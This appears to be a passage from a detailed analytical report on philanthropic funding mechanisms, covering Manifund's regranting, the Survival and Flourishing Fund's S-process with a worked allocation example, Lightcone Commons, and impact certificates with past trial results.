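The regrantors caused none of this, and a conventional foundation with the same backer would have failed in the same way. The lesson for regranting is mainly about when donors pay. Manifund's regrantors spend money that donors have already paid in, so a donor's bankruptcy is less likely to leave a promised grant unpaid, though it could still lead to demands for repayment. Manifund's first round also depended heavily on one anonymous donor, who gave $1.5 million of about $2 million.

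### Manifund since 2023

Manifund began regranting in May 2023, according to its *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023). It started with 14 regrantors, each with $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund chose people who prioritized work on global catastrophes, but they could fund any cause, and the 2025 cycle includes small grants for organ donation and for research into reducing the need for sleep.

Unlike FTX, Manifund published every grant, let anyone add to a regrantor's budget, and did not pay its regrantors. FTX had paid regrantors based partly on the volume of their grants and partly on their quality, which it judged in part by whether its own fund later supported the same projects. Austin Chen of Manifund suspected that this created bad incentives. Paying by volume rewards regrantors for making doubtful grants instead of waiting for good ones.

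By mid-2026, according to the Manifund dashboard, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,400 per grant. Of that total, $2.0 million came from the 2025 cycle's $2.1 million budget.

Regrantors often leave their budgets idle because they have other jobs. More than half of FTX's regrantors had made no grants by June 2022. A few weeks after Manifund issued its first budgets, Chen said grants were going out more slowly than he had expected. Of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, three (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) don't appear in that cycle's list of grants, though they may have withdrawn before receiving a budget. But Manifund can move unspent money to someone more active, and regrantors did spend almost all of the 2025 budget, although it took them 15 months.

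In 2026 Manifund added self-funded regranting for people with at least $50,000 to give who want to choose the grants themselves. The donor is also the regrantor, so Manifund mostly handles administration. It arranges the fiscal sponsorship, gets the agreements signed and sends the money. This is useful to someone whose money is in a donor-advised fund, since most such funds pay only established charities.

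Self-funded regrantors can also lend or invest. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has arranged a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch and investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon. Any repayment or profit normally returns to the regrantor's Manifund account. Self-funding could suit staff at AI companies, who often know which researchers are good but until recently had little cash to give. Manifund wants them to fund part of their own regranting budgets, and has tried this with small grants by Leo Gao.

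Manifund set out two plans for its 2026 cohort. With $2 million, it would support 10 to 15 regrantors, starting with $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, leaving $1 million, presumably to top up the budgets of those who did well. Manifund also published a wish list of regrantors. Many had agreed, and it had yet to hear from many others. The list includes former regrantors, AI company staff, investors, policy specialists, and founders whose organisations started with Manifund grants. Manifund looks for good judgement, a supply of leads, and energy, and would like each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month regranting.

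### The case for regranting, premise by premise

Supporters argue first that regrantors know things about potential grantees that outside donors don't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, mentored Jesse Hoogland before Hoogland had any funding for his research. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a staff review of Manifund's early grants, Richardson points out that an outside donor could easily learn that Hubinger was an expert, but couldn't easily learn which of his former students was about to start something promising. With a regranting budget, Hubinger could act on what he knew. Regrantors often know their grantees personally, so their best information tends to come with a conflict of interest.

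The evidence from FTX supports this premise, at least in its staff's opinion, but the 2025 Manifund grants support it less clearly. Forethought, with $365,000 from five regrantors, and Lightcone, with $135,000 from four, were among the projects that received the most, and both were already known. Manifund says in its guidance that large funders should already be aware of an organisation that has raised $1 million, and Lightcone had received about $4 million from FTX alone. Thomas Larsen, one of the four regrantors who funded Lightcone, gave a different reason, that many of the usual funders wouldn't support it. That may be a good reason to give it money, but it concerns other funders' willingness to give and doesn't depend on private knowledge.

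Speed is easier to verify. Paying within a week is quick for any funder, and Leach's choice between two jobs shows how a few days can matter. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. That conclusion depends on the forecast being right and on the project being useful by the time AI research is automated.

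Speed also helps with what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay, because a regrantor can go first. But if Coefficient Giving would have funded the project anyway, the regrant has mostly saved Coefficient money, so regrantors also have some reason to wait. A reader of Manifund's post suggested that a large funder should repay any smaller one that funded a project first, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly does with its speculation grants.

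Regrantors are also supposed to look for projects instead of waiting for applications. In 2023 Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had ideas for experiments and contacts at AI companies, but he wasn't sure whether he should ask anyone for support, so an open call would probably have missed him. Joel Becker, a regrantor, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and ran welfare tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Manifund contrasted this approach with that of most other funders, including Coefficient, which it described as relying on applications. Coefficient now finds most of its grantees through its own research, so the difference is smaller.

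Manifund's boldest claim is that "many people's first $100k" of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. The logic is sound, and it holds even if the newcomer is a worse grantmaker. Suppose a professional has $20 million and makes the best grants first, so that the first $100,000 does 10 units of good and the last $100,000 does 2. A newcomer with half the skill, whose first $100,000 does 5 units, still does more good than the professional's last $100,000.

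The claim fails if the newcomer's best project was already on the professional's list. The regrant then frees $100,000 of the professional's money for the next project down, which is worth about 2 units, so the newcomer has added 2 units instead of 5. The claim therefore holds only if regrantors find projects that large funders would miss or refuse, which depends on the premises about private knowledge and proactive search.

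A regrantor's own grants also get worse as the budget grows. Late in 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing group Apollo Research, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget. He wrote that he had meant the money for individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but that he still thought Lightcone was worth supporting. If a specialist runs short of opportunities in their field within a budget of around $100,000, it may be better to recruit more regrantors than to give the existing ones more money. Manifund's $5 million plan does some of each.

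Like lottery winners, regrantors may spend more time per dollar than a large foundation's staff. A regrantor who works five hours a month for a year spends 60 hours on a $100,000 budget. Nobody seems to have tested whether the extra hours lead to better grants, for instance by asking reviewers to compare regrants with a foundation's smallest grants without knowing who made each one.

### Timaeus

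Manifund's best evidence for regranting is its grant to Hoogland. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Hoogland's team became Timaeus, which received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn. Coefficient Giving added grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

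Manifund values the regrants as if they had bought shares in a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million. That is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that return, the regrants would now be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund gives as its total regranting budget so far.

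The calculation assumes that donors "buy" the same share of the organisation each year. But in a startup, each new round of investment shrinks the earlier investors' share. If donors had bought 20% in each of the four years from 2023 to 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of their stake. That would reduce the return to about 27 times and the regrants' value to $3.9 million, less than the regranting budget. The value stays above $5.2 million only if each year's donors took less than about 12%. The 20% credited to Timaeus is also a guess, and at 5% the original method values the regrants at $1.9 million.

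A more basic problem is that the size of a grant measures spending rather than results. Coefficient will spend $160 million on Resolution, but whether that reduces the risk from AI depends on work Resolution has yet to do. Judged by grant size, a research group that needs expensive computers looks more successful than an equally good one that works on paper. Grant size also depends on how much money is available. Coefficient's spending in this area has grown about sixfold since 2024, so an organisation of the same quality can expect a much larger grant than before.

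The grant is still evidence that Timaeus is competent, because Coefficient's staff could examine three years of its work and wouldn't have committed $160 million to people they thought were incompetent. Richardson also lists some direct results, including several papers, a conference, and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He believes the early research showed that the approach was worth pursuing, but says he isn't well placed to judge the research and calls his reviews low-confidence.

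Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without the regrants, but credits Manifund with getting it started several months sooner and in a stronger position. Hoogland also says the regrants let the team start months earlier, and he is fairly sure that the public endorsements helped to win over the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has reason to be generous to an early backer, but the mechanism he describes is believable. If there was an 80% chance that Timaeus would have reached the same point without Manifund, the regrants can be credited with about $1.5 million of the $7.6 million, or about $800,000 of the $3.9 million. Both sums are several times the $143,200 spent, but far below the total regranting budget. Neither includes the value of the months saved, which might be larger.

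Four regrantors backed the same project, but Manifund says that two of them, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because Hubinger had endorsed it. The four decisions were therefore not independent, and the case mostly shows that one well-informed person was right.

The 53-fold return also doesn't distinguish regranting from other ways of giving early, since everyone who gave in 2023 got the same return. By Manifund's own arithmetic, the $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses several evaluators and a formula, would now be worth about $24 million. The regrantors were a few months faster.

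Manifund picked Timaeus because it turned out so well, and says it may be the best AI safety grant anyone made in 2023 by this measure. With hits-based giving, it is fair to compare one large success with the cost of the whole programme, but that comparison is much weaker evidence of what the next $5 million will achieve. If each of the 201 projects had a 1 in 201 chance of a success on this scale, a programme of the same size and quality would have a 37% chance of producing none. A donor would learn more if the other 200 projects were valued by the same method.

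### Three other grants

Manifund describes other successes. It asked Claude to rank its past regrants and presented the first five and the eighth, so these are selected cases too, but they differ in useful ways.

Apollo Research received $335,000 from three regrantors between August and December 2023. It has since built some of the first tests for scheming, examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and grown to about 40 people. Manifund estimates a return of about ten times, based on its guess that Apollo raised roughly $20 million from investors in 2026. Investors care about future profits, so this figure is an even weaker measure of safety benefit than Coefficient's grant. Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the regrants. It would almost certainly have existed without them, and Manifund itself calls the case less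 exciting for that reason.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, received about $38,000 in regrants in 2023 and 2024. It had been running part-time on $35,000 a year and had no other outside funder. Becker said at the time that philanthropists stayed away because they lacked expertise on China and feared the politics, and that advertisers were nervous too. The regrants let the founder cut back on the consulting that supported him. The newsletter's audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000, it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it, and it now has five full-time staff. The regrants probably made more difference here than at Apollo, for about a ninth of the money. The connection to existential risk is less direct, though, since it depends on better-informed readers making better decisions about AI.

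Richardson names three regrants as clear successes: one to Timaeus, one to ChinaTalk and one for a survey of AI safety research in 2024. The survey looks like the weakest of the three. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic version and up to $17,000 for a fuller one. Nanda and Kidd quickly gave $9,000, and others, including Open Philanthropy, gave at least $12,000 more. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker had noticed the project in a Manifund post. The survey came out that December and received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's. Leech never produced the polished report for policymakers planned for the fuller version, and put the spare money towards the next edition. Nanda was less convinced than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant.

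## The S-process for combining several evaluators' judgements

When two regrantors like the same project, each has some reason to wait for the other to pay. The S-process is meant to solve this: several evaluators advise on one pool of money, and software works out whose share pays for what. As in regranting, a single enthusiastic evaluator can win money for a project that doesn't interest the others, but the evaluators discuss the projects first and the funder makes the final decision. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, and the S stands for "simulation".

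Evaluators disagree about projects, and funders disagree about which evaluators to trust. Projects that only one evaluator values highly tend to go unfunded under both score averaging, which the Long-Term Future Fund used, and majority voting. Neither method shows how much money a project could use or accommodates funders who trust different evaluators.

### How a round works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its evaluators recommenders and chooses them together with the funders. It planned for twelve in its 2026 Main Round, with six in a general track. Three others would pay special attention to projects that use AI to protect freedom, and three to projects that use it to help people with little power.

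Recommenders skim every eligible application and choose some to study. For each one they study, they draw a marginal value curve, which shows how much good each additional dollar would do, given what the project has already received. A curve might start high because the first $100,000 would keep a good researcher from leaving, fall by half for the next $200,000, and reach zero at $500,000 because the group couldn't use any more.

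The recommenders then meet several times. They vote on what to discuss, try to change each other's minds, and redraw their curves. Meanwhile, the funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how the value of deferring to that person falls as they allocate more money.

The software uses the funder's curves to divide the money among the recommenders. As Mowshowitz describes it, the recommenders then take turns, and on each turn some of one recommender's money goes to the project with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves. A project's remaining value depends on everything it has received so far, including from other recommenders. Participants can change a curve and see who would gain or lose, and this simulation gives the S-process its name. At the end, the funder can adjust the amounts or make grants that the process didn't recommend.

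### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $200,000 and two recommenders, Ines and Tom. The funder values the first $100,000 that goes through Ines at 10 per dollar and the second at 6. For Tom, the values are 8 and 5. The first $100,000 therefore goes through Ines (10) and the next through Tom (8). If the funder had another $100,000, it would go through Ines (6).

Ines and Tom value three projects as follows. Neither sees any value in giving a project more than $100,000. To keep the example short, the software hands out $50,000 at a time.

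| Value per dollar | Research lab | Training course | Policy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, first $50,000 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Ines, second $50,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Tom, first $50,000 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Tom, second $50,000 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

1. Ines goes first, and her money goes to the lab (10).
2. Tom's goes to the policy group (8).
3. Ines now values the lab's second $50,000 at 8 and the course's first at 7, so the lab gets her money again.
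4. Tom values the course's first $50,000 at 7 and the policy group's second at 4, so the course gets his.

The lab ends up with $100,000, and the course and the policy group with $50,000 each. If the funder had averaged the two sets of values, the lab would have scored 7.5 for its first $50,000 and 6 for its second, the course 7 and 5, and the policy group 4.5 and 2. The four best $50,000 grants would have gone to the lab and the course, leaving the policy group with nothing.

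Averaging isn't obviously the worse method here. If the two recommenders are equally reliable and mean the same thing by their numbers, the averaged values of the four grants total 25.5 under averaging and 25 under the S-process. The case for the S-process depends on Tom knowing something about the policy group that Ines doesn't. If her 1 means she has never looked at the group, it makes sense to let Tom go ahead. If it means she knows the director misled a previous funder, Tom is about to waste $50,000, and only the discussion or the funder can prevent it. In a round with 200 applications, many low values probably come from recommenders who haven't looked at the application, which favours the S-process.

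The Survival and Flourishing Fund hedges between the two approaches. In 2025 it added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's, giving each person equal influence. About 10% of the money went through it.

### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of the same rule that is easier to follow by hand. Each evaluator writes a funding order (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). For example, an evaluator might fund project Alpha until more money there would do no more good than at project Beta, then fund both until more money at either would do no more good than at Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both.

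When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. For example, if one funder is giving away $100 and another $300, and both want to fund an $80 project, the first pays $20 and the second pays $60. If they want to give different amounts, they share the cost up to the lower amount, and the funder willing to give more pays the rest. Two funders with equal budgets, one willing to go to $100,000 and the other to $150,000, would pay $50,000 and $100,000. Evaluators split costs in the same way, according to how much money funders have assigned to each of them.

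Exaggeration doesn't help under this rule. If Ines multiplied all her values by ten, her turns would go to the same projects, because the software compares her values only with each other. But hiding one's interest can help. If the $100 funder leaves the $80 project off the list, the other funder pays the whole $80 and the first has $20 more for projects that nobody else wants. In the second example, the less keen funder could claim to want the project to get only $40,000. That funder would then pay $20,000 instead of $50,000, and the project would still get its $150,000. A large funder can also bring less money to the round. If the $300 funder brought only $100 and gave the other $200 privately, the two would pay $40 each for the $80 project. All of these tricks rely on the other funder reporting honestly, because a project that both leave off their lists gets nothing.

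Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do so without making it obvious. By default, everyone on Lightcone Commons can see everyone else's funding order, and funders can respond to each other's changes until all of them approve the result. He also credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with shutting out people who try to game it. His view that gaming would be obvious seems a bit optimistic for the new platform, where evaluators may ignore any application outside their field. An evaluator who strategically leaves out a popular project then looks like one who never opened the application. The small number of participants and the prospect of more rounds together probably protect against gaming better than the rule does.

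### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund has done with it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Tallinn. It calls itself a virtual fund because it organises applications and evaluations while donors decide whether to pay. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software.

Its rounds have repeatedly exceeded the fund's estimates. In 2025 the fund expected to recommend $10–20 million and, with twelve recommenders, recommended $34.33 million. For the 2026 Main Round it expected $14–28 million, and the total came to $63.64 million after Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The curves make this growth manageable because they already show where the next dollar should go. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond those Tallinn was willing to fund, so that other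 donors could use the same evaluations.

The S-process can depart far from a consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that it favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2025, the recommenders of a single track accounted for all the money in about a third of the Fund's 88 recommendations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the three recommenders on the freedom track and nothing through the Synthetic Mean Recommender. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the mean. These figures aren't a clean comparison of the two methods, because a project that one recommender has already funded generously has less use for money from the mean.

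Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disendorse it. In 2025 at least two disendorsed a recommended grant of $667,000 to the company Ovelle Bio, and at least one disendorsed a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology, but both grants stayed on the list of recommendations.

Funders' trust in recommenders can matter more than planned budgets. The fund had expected $2–4 million to go through the freedom recommenders in 2025, but $13.99 million did. The fairness recommenders, with the same planned budget, directed only $1.8 million. So a recommender's influence in the S-process depends on convincing the funder, whereas a regrantor knows the budget from the start.

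In 2026 both funders contributed to 70 of the 115 grants, and Tallinn alone funded the other 45. Their shares varied widely. Dovetail, which does mathematical research on AI agents, received $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while Oath Technologies received $2.73 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz. If the two had trusted the same recommenders to the same degree and not adjusted the results, their shares would have been roughly the same for every project. Evidently they trusted recommenders differently, adjusted the results, or both, so a single ranking would have suited at least one of them badly.

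Lightcone Infrastructure received the most in 2026, about $3.7 million including a matching pledge. METR got $2.2 million, and PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, got $1.5 million. The process also supported work that may not interest donors who care only about AI risk, including longevity research, the Institute for Family Studies, and education and advocacy for self-governing jurisdictions. Tallinn deliberately picks recommenders with different worldviews. The fund also planned three separate 2026 rounds of $2–4 million each, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with results due by the end of November.

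### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, a long time for a project about to run out of money. The fund therefore lets trusted individuals, called speculators, make speculation grants from their own budgets at any time of year. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the speculators, and an application to the fund is automatically also a request for a speculation grant.

If the main round's recommendation is larger than the speculation grant, the project receives the difference, and if it is smaller, the project keeps the full grant. In 2025 Palisade Research received $205,000 in speculation funding before the main round's recommendation of $1.13 million, so it was due another $928,000, all of it as a matching pledge. The Secure AI Project received $520,000 before a recommendation of $383,000, and kept the extra $137,000.

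The fund repays speculators' budgets when it settles the grants after a round. Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement. Habryka explains that if a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. This partly addresses the problem of funders waiting for each other, because going first costs the grantor nothing if the evaluators later agree. It also rewards grantors for predicting what evaluators will like, which may differ from what does the most good. Habryka encourages funders to give bigger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out well, and to repay part of the cost of a grant that almost succeeded in the round.

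Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026 alone. In 2025, recommendations covered about $7.1 million of the speculation grants to recommended organisations, while $0.59 million exceeded what the recommenders thought those organisations should get. This suggests that speculators were seldom far too generous, but the figures leave out any grants to organisations that the round then rejected.

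Speculators have also become gatekeepers. Only a speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add others but rarely do. One speculator's approval is enough, so the first stage also favours projects with a single enthusiast. But the recommenders will probably never see an application that no speculator backs.

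### Complaints from recommenders

In summer 2026 a recommender from the general track, Zach Stein-Perlman, published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) while the funders were still deciding what to fund. He thinks the fund runs the process badly, but he likes the basic idea because it can fund the projects that look best from each of several perspectives without the funder giving up much power. He guesses that the fund's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

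Much of his complaint is about time. The compulsory tasks alone took him much longer than the nominal 30 hours. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring his interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. He believes he read no application in full, partly because they were so long, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The software sometimes deleted his changes. There was little training, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

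Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied in the comments. He said the number of proposals had grown from about 120 to about 200 in a year, but recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 and could divide the work through the software. That leaves about 35 minutes for each of the 50 if a recommender spends one hour skimming and none in meetings. He found one case in the edit log where the software had reverted a note by Stein-Perlman and three where it had cut one short, and he offered to restore them. He also corrected some errors, including the claim that the company does no user interviews.

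The reply defends the fund fairly well on the details, but doesn't show that a recommender can do the job in 30 hours. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, says he has sometimes spent several times that, and that in 2026 the process "was clearly breaking down". He thinks Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms were valid, but still views the fund positively overall. Another recommender from the round endorsed the whole post in the comments. So at least three of the twelve recommenders saw serious problems, though unhappy recommenders were presumably more likely to write about the round.

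Some of the growth in applications was deliberate. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, urged his audience to apply while he was a recommender, which the fund's rules allow. Ashkie resists shortening the form because he expects that to bring in more low-effort applications, which would take attention away from serious ones. Stein-Perlman thinks the long form drives away promising projects. Both could be right, and the best length depends on how many people are available to read applications.

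These are administrative faults, and more staff, better software and a shorter list would fix most of them without any change to the formula. Problems with the curves themselves are harder to classify. Stein-Perlman describes an experienced recommender whose curves initially gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and who raised the limit for some applicants after he objected. (The commenter who endorsed his post suspected that this was about them, and thought the figure made more sense in context.) Seven projects in the round ended up with more than $1.7 million, counting matching pledges, so the limit could have affected grants. Training would help, but careless curves will distort grants under any rule that uses curves to allocate money.

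Matching pledges make this worse. Since 2025 applicants have been able to take some of their funding as matching pledges, at a rate they choose, and the algorithm raises the evaluations of those who do. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, accepted a pledge of $696,000 at a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to collect the full amount. The pledge is a bargain for Tallinn if it attracts that money, but if other donors would have given the $2.8 million anyway, it is equivalent to an ordinary grant and the higher evaluation is a mistake. Stein-Perlman expects that several recommenders left the matching settings at their defaults.

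Other problems come from the rule itself, so better administration wouldn't remove them. Applicants can't predict what they will get, because a grant depends on every recommender's curves, how much the funders trust each recommender, and a total that nobody fixes until the end. Stein-Perlman accepts that some of this unpredictability is inevitable if funders are to keep control. Mowshowitz adds that one number per dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he sees no way to avoid that without making the process even more complicated.

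### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform is a useful test of this distinction because it keeps the rule but changes much of the administration. He and his team had helped develop the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme in 2023 with its own recommenders, accounted for $9.62 million of the $21.29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for one round.

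Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months instead of one a year. The application has four required sections, and applicants can keep editing it after submitting it. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. The algorithm gives matching pledges no special treatment, and an application doesn't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. For the first round, applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due around 23 October, a gap of about two months, compared with about five at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Individuals can apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor, because the platform provides one if their work qualifies as charitable.

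The time estimates are also more realistic. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 each round. He thinks funders who bring their own evaluator could decide in two or three hours, while those who need to work out which evaluators to trust should allow about 10, and those who want to choose projects themselves about 50. The option of deciding in a few hours may be the platform's biggest attraction for a busy person with a few million dollars to give.

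The new platform doesn't require evaluators to read every application, so an unusual project might interest nobody enough to open it. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as Habryka understands it, at least one recommender investigated every eligible application. Staff on the new platform give each application several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators see it, and one reader asked how much those ratings would affect where the money goes. Habryka also chooses all the evaluators except those whom funders bring themselves. He and his staff therefore have some of the influence that speculators had, and their organisation also applies for grants from the same funders.

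Funders pay a fee on top of their grants, equal to 2% of the grant amount for the evaluators and 3% for the platform, with discounts for large donors. At the full rate, $20 million of grants brings evaluators $400,000 and the platform $600,000, and an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. FTX's regrantors were also paid partly by volume, but they could increase that volume themselves, whereas S-process evaluators have to persuade funders to trust them. That should reward clear reasoning, but it may also reward fame and confidence.

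Funders can watch the evaluators argue, simulate where their money would go, and leave at any time before they lock in their decisions. They then have two months to pay, and the platform permanently excludes anyone who doesn't. This is convenient for donors but gives grantees less protection than Manifund's prepaid budgets do. Habryka says he would try to find a replacement for a funder who defaulted.

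At the launch he expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. Two anonymous donors, two existing funds and two smaller donors brought the tentative total to about $24 million, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz were providing roughly 60%. The platform also shares applications with other funders. It imported recent ones from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and people who apply through the Epistemics Fund, which the non-profit Ought sponsors, automatically enter the standard round too, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

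By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on what it had funded. Manifund has estimated the money from the platform in 2026 at $45 million. The second round's recommendations aren't due until January 2027, so the first round seems to have been about twice as large as Habryka had planned. Applicants and evaluators probably began it with a poor idea of how much money there would be, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

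## Impact certificates and retroactive funding

Lottery winners, regrantors and S-process evaluators all have to guess which projects will go well. In retroactive funding, the funder pays for work that has already succeeded. The people doing the work still need money in the meantime, and impact certificates are one way to get it. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a particular piece of charitable work and to any money later paid for it. Investors fund the work by buying certificates at the start, and hope to sell them to a retroactive funder at a profit.

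Prizes, like impact certificates, reward finished work, but entrants have to cover their own costs until someone wins. A certificate lets them sell part of the possible prize in advance. In a social impact bond, investors pay for a social programme, and a government or foundation repays them with a return if the programme meets targets set in a contract, such as a fall in reoffending. The eventual buyer of a certificate usually has no contract in advance and decides what the work was worth after it is done. Company shares give their owner a claim on future profits and often a vote, while a certificate gives neither and normally covers one project instead of a whole organisation.

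### From issue to retirement

The founder of a project describes the work, its dates and its contributors, and decides how much of the credit to sell. The description has to be specific so that the founder doesn't sell the same credit twice, for example by selling the credit for a conference and later the credit for a year of "community building" that included it.

OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students, went through the cycle in 2023. Saul Munn, one of its founders, kept 22% of the certificates, and three investors bought the rest. The largest investor, Domenic Denicola, paid $3,306, which valued the whole project at about $5,000. The pilot event attracted 31 competitors, and the retroactive funders then valued the project at $9,200. They paid Denicola $6,072 and Munn $2,024, according to *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* on Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog,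 ran the trial with Manifund and its sister company Manifold, a prediction market site.

A retroactive funder can keep the certificates, resell them or retire them. Retired certificates can't be resold, so their last owner keeps the credit permanently, much as a company retires a carbon credit so that nobody else can count the same tonne. Convention determines what owning the credit means. Ben Kuhn, who sold half the impact of a blog post in an early trial, told readers to think of the post as only half as much of a good deed on his part.

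Astral Codex Ten suggests that buyers set a fair price by asking how much they would have granted in advance for the same result. In its example, an animal charity would have spent up to $75,000 to get a law passed, so it pays $75,000 to two investors who had put in $25,000 each.

### The investor's sum

Suppose investors pay the full $20,000 cost of a project in return for all of its certificates. If the project succeeds, a retroactive funder will buy the certificates for $100,000, and if it fails they are worthless. Investors break even on average if the chance of success is 20%. With a 25% chance, the certificates are worth $25,000 on average, so the project is worth backing. With a 15% chance, they are worth $15,000, and investors should expect to lose $5,000.

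All of this assumes that a buyer will appear. An investor who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should value the first project at $12,500 and not fund it. The project would then need a 40% chance of success to break even, so doubt about the buyer first rules out the long shots, which certificates are supposed to help. Delay also raises the amount an investor needs to get back. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere needs $22,050 after two years. If they are 90% confident that a buyer will appear, the first project, with its 25% chance of success, returns $22,500 on average, which leaves $450 to compensate for the risk and effort.

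The retroactive funder has to set the price by the value of a project's result rather than its cost. Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a 25% chance of success. If the funder pays $20,000 only when it succeeds, an investor who covered the cost gets back $5,000 on average, so only projects certain to succeed would be worth funding.

Paying $100,000 for work that cost $20,000 can still save the retroactive funder money, depending on how well it could have picked projects itself. If its picks had the same 25% chance of success, four ordinary grants would have produced one success on average, for $80,000. If only one in ten of its picks would have worked, each success would have cost $200,000 on average, twice the price of the certificate. So certificates make sense for the funder when investors are better at choosing projects, or when choosing would take a lot of staff time.

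### The trials

The table leaves out one large sale in 2021, described below. The project counts for the two essay contests come from Manifund's list of its rounds.

| Trial | Projects | Investors put in | Retroactive buyers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact purchase, 2015 | 8 submitted in the first round | Nothing, as the work was already finished | $10,000 planned |
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | 18 funded | $33,220 | About $31,000 |
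| AI Worldviews essay contest, 2023 | 12 listed | No figure | No winners among the entries |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 12 paid | No figure | $16,000 |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | 9 listed | Nothing | $6,000 in prizes |
| Astral Codex Ten impact market, 2024 | 12 funded | About $50,000 | Due in 2025 |

Paul Christiano, who also ran the first donor lottery, started the first of these with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, they offered to buy finished work in ten rounds of $1,000. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) describes eight submissions, including research, party planning and mentoring. Christiano and Grace bought two. One was Kuhn's post reviewing research on donation matching, bought at a price that valued the whole post at about $1,200. They didn't try to value three of the others. For example, one seller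 had persuaded people to translate papers, and they couldn't separate the persuading from the translating.

In the next round, they valued the founding of a local group, EA Melbourne, at $70,000, according to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase round 2*, so a $1,000 budget would buy 1.4% of it. A small resale market appeared. The Impact Purchase lists an outside buyer who bought a third of Kuhn's post for $400, the original price, and 0.4% of EA Melbourne at a price that valued the whole at $50,000. By December, The Impact Purchase had spent half of its $10,000. It then dropped an auction designed to reward honest asking prices, because it took too much of everyone's time. For the final round, sellers only had to send a sentence and a price.

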